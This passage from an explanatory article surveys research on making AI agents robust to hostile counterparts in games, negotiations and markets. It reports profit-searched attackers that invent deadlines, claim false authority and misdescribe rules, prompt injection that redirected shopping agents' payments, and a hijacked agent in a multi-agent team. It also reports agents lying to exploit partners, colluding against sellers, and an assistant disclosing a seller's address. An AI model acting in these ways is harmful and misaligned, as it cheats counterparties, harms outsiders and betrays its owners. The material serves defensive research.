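*JaxAHT* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives less support to ROTATE. It compares methods on two kitchen tasks, two foraging games and a small version of the card game Hanabi, with strict limits on training time and up to 140 settings tried for each method on each task. ROTATE was among the three strongest methods, but none was best on every task. Another of the three, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no adversary. It trains the agent with partners from separate training runs, saved at different levels of skill. The benchmark's corresponding author, Caroline Wang, is also ROTATE's first author, so the result does not come from a rival group. The comparison included no method that minimizes payoff, so it cannot rank the two objectives.

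The benchmark also revealed a problem for any method that estimates regret. Agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher with a given partner than the supposed best reply, an agent trained with that partner alone. Some partners are so hard to learn from that a network starting from scratch never finds the best reply. The estimated regret is then too low, and an adversary that selects partners for high regret may skip those from whom the agent could learn a lot.

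### Partners who want the agent to fail

The cooking tests favour regret partly by design. Wang and colleagues assume that teammates are competent and act in good faith, and they ensured that their test teammates were competent. Shared rewards are also standard in newer work on ad hoc teamwork, such as *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026). An agent that has practised with saboteurs might cope better with a real one, but these tests were not designed to measure that.

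*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a game with real opponents, in which a Blue team has to find and capture a hidden flag before time runs out while a Red team that knows where the flag is defends it. Blue's regret is how much worse it did than it could have done against the same defence if it had known the flag's location.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the choice of objective still matters. Suppose Blue can search only one side. If it picks the correct side, it captures the flag 90% of the time on the left but 20% of the time on the right.

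| Rule | Chance of searching left | Success if the flag is on the left | Success if it is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| Minimax regret | 82% | 74% | 4% |

Under maximin, Blue mostly goes right, where it will probably fail anyway. When minimizing regret, Blue gives up most of its small chance of success on the right for a much larger chance on the left. But if Red can choose where to hide the flag, it will choose the right, and Blue would then do better with maximin.

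Aggarwal and How propose minimizing regret over a belief set in which unlikely locations stay unlikely. Suppose Blue's forecast gives five locations probabilities of 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%, and the limit for unlikely locations is 12%. The probabilities of the last two locations then cannot exceed 12%, but the third location's can rise from 15% to 100%. Under ε-contamination with ε = 0.12, it could rise only to about 25%.

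In the experiments, teams trained this way had a substantially better worst case across flag locations than teams that relied on a single forecast. Blue is also guaranteed to do at most a fixed amount worse than a fully informed team, for every belief in the set. This guarantee holds for a given Red strategy, so it protects Blue against surprises about where the flag is but not against a change in how Red defends it.

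## Tests of language-model agents against hostile counterparts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can bargain, bid or trade by reading and writing ordinary text. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and can change with the wording of a message, so nobody can write out its strategy and compute the worst case. Researchers instead test it against hostile counterparts and measure how much it loses. Any loss they find shows that the agent's worst case is at least that bad, but if they find none, a more thorough search might still find one.

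### Penalizing exploitation in training

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, tried to train two small models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to resist exploitation. Each has about four billion parameters. The method, SEPO, rewards a model for

u − λ₁e − λ₂c − λ₃x.

Here u is the model's average payoff with cooperative opponents, and e is how much adversarial opponents gain compared with a fair outcome. The collusion term c measures how readily the model joins a partner in harmful coordination, and x measures harm outside the interaction. The weights λ vary by game.

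Each model first learned to imitate scripted players through ordinary fine-tuning, then practised with the SEPO reward. The five games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction, Kuhn poker and two negotiation games. In the harder negotiation game, two players divide books, hats and balls, and each knows only its own values. If their demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

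| Stage | Payoff | Exploitation | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.04 | 0.06 | 70% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 7.05 | 6.03 | 56% |
| After SEPO | 10.93 | 0.14 | 60% |

SEPO raised the payoff by 81% over the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it slightly but made the model easy for greedy opponents to exploit, apparently because it had learned to concede on every item. SEPO reversed most of this effect, but the model was still slightly more exploitable than before any training.

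The other results are mixed. SEPO cut Qwen's exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 5 to 1.25 but did not reduce Gemma's. In the harder negotiation game, Qwen was more exploitable after training than before. In Kuhn poker, its exploitation fell to zero partway through training and then rose to 0.85, higher than at the start.

Even a score of zero does not guarantee that an agent is unexploitable. Arumugam and colleagues stress that they measure exploitation by a fixed pool of adversaries, not the true worst case. In Kuhn poker, the pool has only two players, one that stays close to equilibrium and one that always bets. An agent that bet only with the best card would look unexploitable against both, but an opponent that noticed the habit could fold to every bet.

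SEPO also differs from a payoff guarantee. In the simpler negotiation game, each player asks for between 1 and 9 of 10 points, and both get nothing if the requests add up to more than 10. An agent can guarantee itself at most 1 point, by asking for 1. This maximin agent lets a greedy counterpart take 8 points, which SEPO penalizes. An agent that always asks for 5 denies the greedy counterpart any gain, but it guarantees itself nothing.

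### Harm to people outside the game

The penalties for collusion and outside harm cover harms that a guarantee about the agent's own payoff leaves out. Arumugam and colleagues imagine two purchasing agents settling on a pricing pattern that suits both their owners but raises costs for consumers. Both agents' payoffs could be far above their security levels.

Suppose two bidders in their auction game each value an item at 4 and can bid 1, 2 or 3. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, and a tie gives each bidder half the profit. If both bid 3, each expects 1/2, which is also the security level, and the seller receives 3. Colluding to bid 1 raises each bidder's expected payoff to 3/2 and cuts the seller's revenue to 1, so collusion is an improvement when judged only by the bidders' own payoffs.

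SEPO covers this case only through the collusion penalty. In auctions, the outside-harm term x measures whether the item goes to the bidder who values it most, so it does not count the seller's loss when both bidders value the item equally. In negotiation, x is the share of failed deals, which hurt the negotiators themselves. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that such training protects outsiders. Someone still has to decide whose losses count and how to measure them.

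### Counterparts trained for profit

Scripted adversaries do not adapt. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) instead used GPT-5.2 as the attacker and searched for instructions that made it effective against each of six models. A program wrote variants of the instructions, tried each against the target, kept those that earned the most and repeated the process. It selected variants only by profit, so it needed no list of known attacks.

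In one game, the players negotiate over how to split 100 points, and each loses 30 points if they reach a deal. If they fail to agree, both get 0, so the target's security level is 0. Any deal creates a joint gain of 40. The table gives average profits over 20 games, and its last column shows the target's results after the researchers added rules to its instructions.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
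|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the players split the gain about equally. Afterwards, every target did worse on average than it would have by refusing every deal. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points in return for giving up 30. The averages for GPT-5.2 imply that it failed to reach a deal about a third of the time and lost about 20 points whenever it did.

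In the other three games, the attackers also did better after the search. In one of these games, two players can fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each, and they get their money back if it doesn't go ahead. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100.

The successful attackers invented deadlines and spending limits, claimed authority they did not have, and misdescribed the rules. Wang and colleagues found that these attackers relied mainly on negotiation tactics, which may appear harmless in a conventional security test.

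Each target model produced the added rules by summarizing its own worst mistakes as a short list of advice. Against the same attackers as before, these rules brought every target back above zero, though still far below an equal split. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the improved targets also hold up against newly trained attackers in most settings, with a minority needing further rounds. The targets were all models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may resist better.

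### Cooperating without being exploited

An agent could avoid these losses by refusing to deal with anyone, but it would also give up every gain from cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) look for a better compromise in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and the players must talk to find out who values them more. Each then asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

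If the player who values the coins more always takes all ten, each player averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, each averages 27.5. Asking for ten gets an agent the most coins whatever its counterpart does, and the worst case is that the counterpart also asks for ten. The security level is therefore 27.5, and "always ask for ten" is the maximin strategy. All the models tested learned this kind of greedy play under ordinary reinforcement learning.

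Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a training method whose result resembles tit-for-tat. It reinforces actions that help the agent's counterpart when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when the agent has done worse.

| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's average | Counterpart's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for joint payoff | Same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
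| Trained for joint payoff | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, which they call "not straightforward to define in general-sum games". The security level is a good definition, though, and is easy to compute here. Advantage Alignment falls only 1.3 short of it against greedy agents, and earns 14 more than the maximin strategy when each plays against copies of itself. Unlike ARCTIC, an Advantage Alignment agent does not track how much it can still risk losing, so a cleverer opponent might push it more than 1.3 below the security level.

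They also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed counterpart. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the learner learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the Advantage Alignment agent resists selfish counterparts, but a malicious one would be willing to lose coins to do harm. The training is also unreliable, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play.

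Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents sampling their actions from Bayesian beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in many repeated games. The proof assumes that each agent's beliefs give some probability to how the others actually play, which is the realizability problem again. The experiments pair each agent with a copy of itself. The theorem may help to predict how markets of well-behaved agents behave, but it does not limit how much a hostile agent can take from the others.

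### A hostile member of the team

Many applications divide a task among several language-model agents, and the hostile party may be one of those agents, taken over by an attacker. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) treats the design of such a team as a game. A designer model chooses the agents, their tools and which agents may communicate with each other. An adversary model then picks an agent to take over and rewrites its instructions to cause as much harm as possible. The designer model receives the strongest attacks and produces another design.

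The designer maximizes the sum of the quality of the team's work when there is no attack and the team's safety under the worst attack. This sum has the same form as the ε-contamination rule, except that its two terms measure different quantities. Another model rates safety from 1 to 5 based on how harmful the team's actions are.

| Task | Original team, no attack | Original team, attacked | Redesigned team, attacked |
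|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

In the redesigned teams, one agent often requests an action, another drafts it and a third approves it, so a single compromised agent has to deceive the others.

Planning for a larger number of compromised agents lowered the quality of the teams' work. When the designer planned for three instead of one, the personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5, while its safety score rose only from 4.0 to 4.2. The coding team's quality and safety scores both fell.

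"Worst case" has a limited meaning here too, because the adversary makes 25 attempts and the scores under attack are averages over the five most harmful. Nöther and colleagues found that further attempts rarely produced stronger attacks, but that may be due as much to the adversary model's limits as to the team's resistance to attack.

### Exact worst cases for written programs

A language model can also write a program to play the game for it. In a small game, a computer can calculate the program's exploitability exactly. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's dice in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Their system had a Google model repeatedly rewrite a search program and keep the versions that played best.

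The best versions had an exploitability of 0.907 in Leduc and 0.475 in Liar's dice. These are poor guarantees, but the system selected programs for winning and did not reward a good worst case. For comparison, the near-equilibrium strategy in the SafeAdapt-Poker experiments had an exploitability of 0.016 in Leduc, although the two papers may scale the figure differently.

Adding a component that guesses an opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability to 1.207 in Leduc and 0.570 in Liar's dice. Li and colleagues explain that an opponent can act deceptively to make those guesses wrong. The safe poker methods limit their reliance on predictions for the same reason.

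Exact figures are still useful, because a designer who knows that a program can lose 0.907 per game can reject it or ask for a better one. For an agent that chooses each move by generating text, the designer knows only the losses that testers happened to find.

### Agents in markets

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees during one week in December 2025. Each agent had a $100 budget and closed deals without consulting the employee it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

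In parallel markets where the deals were only simulated, some participants had a weaker model as their agent. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying; the median price was $12. Owners did not notice the difference, rating the weaker model's deals 4.06 and the stronger model's 4.05 on a scale where 4 is fair. An owner's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe from exploitation. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial, so hostile traders could presumably have taken more.

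Manipulative sellers took more money in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market built by Microsoft in which customer agents buy from business agents. Some sellers hid instructions to the customer's model in their messages, an attack known as prompt injection. InfoQ (2025) reports that GPT-4o and two smaller models then sent all their payments to the manipulative seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attacks. Microsoft also found that customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Most models did worse when they saw more search results.

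According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked an agent running a shop with real goods into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Studies of larger markets have produced less evidence about hostility, though they indicate that an agent can do badly without anyone attacking it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group that traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting prices, and the second group lost money. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. Prices settled more slowly than with people, or not at all, and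 the markets allocated goods less efficiently.

Consumer purchases by agents are still rare. *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer* (Brodzinski, 2026) cites reports that agents booked four Uber rides in a quarter and placed about 500 Uber Eats orders in a week. Little has been recorded yet about how hostile sellers treat such agents in practice.

### Why nobody can list every hostile message

The linear program for maximin needs one constraint for each action the counterpart could take. A 50-word message drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary can take 10²⁰⁰ forms, and a conversation contains many messages. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these, and a model may respond differently to two messages that mean the same thing to a person.

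The size of the list would not matter if the agent ignored the messages. In the game with 100 points, payoffs depend only on the split the players accept. A three-line program that rejects any split giving it less than 30 is safe, whatever its counterpart writes. A language model is vulnerable because a message can change which splits it accepts. In general, the only way to find out whether a message will do this is to try it.

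Outside such games, a counterpart can also use language to propose things the designer never considered. A seller can suggest a subscription, ask for a password or offer a refund through another website. The methods for computing guarantees require the payoffs and options to be specified in advance, and a conversation can add to both.

### What caps can guarantee

A cap limits what the agent can do, so it works without a list of messages. Suppose an agent can spend only from an account that holds B dollars, and it cannot borrow, sign contracts or give away anything else. Its owner can then lose at most B dollars, however persuasive the counterpart is. If the agent could guarantee no loss by never trading, the cap makes it B-safe in the sense used for ε-safe strategies.

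This guarantee holds but may be loose, since a hostile seller can take all of B. A lower cap reduces that loss but also rules out more good purchases. The cap must apply to total spending, because an agent limited to $10 per payment could still lose $10,000 over a thousand payments. The cap could rise with the agent's profits, as the ledger did in poker, if the owner can measure them reliably.

A limit on the terms of each deal can be much tighter. Software that blocked every split giving the target less than 30 points would have protected all six models from any loss to the profit-trained attackers, without blocking any profitable deal. But the designer has to know what a deal is worth. For example, a buyer who values a bicycle at $80 and refuses to pay more can still lose $80 if the bicycle never arrives.

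Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe software that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before the other side receives it. The check has to run outside the model because a persuasive message can lead the model to break its own rules. Their auction experiment shows that good rules are not enough on their own. Bidding one's true value was the best strategy whatever the others did. One model did so in all 30 trials, but the other did so in only one.

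Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a payment protocol that can show what each party saw before a disputed purchase. These records may help settle who is at fault, but they do not stop the agent from buying something its owner never approved or cap its spending.

Some losses do not involve money leaving an account. In *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, Kinchlow (2026) reports that Meta's assistant gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's address and arranged a sale, and the buyer turned up at the seller's home unexpectedly. A spending cap would not have prevented this, but a limit on the assistant's authority could have, because an agent cannot reveal an address it cannot read.

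Budget caps also protect only the agent's owner. Two bidding agents with strict budgets can still both bid 1 and leave the seller with a third of the price.
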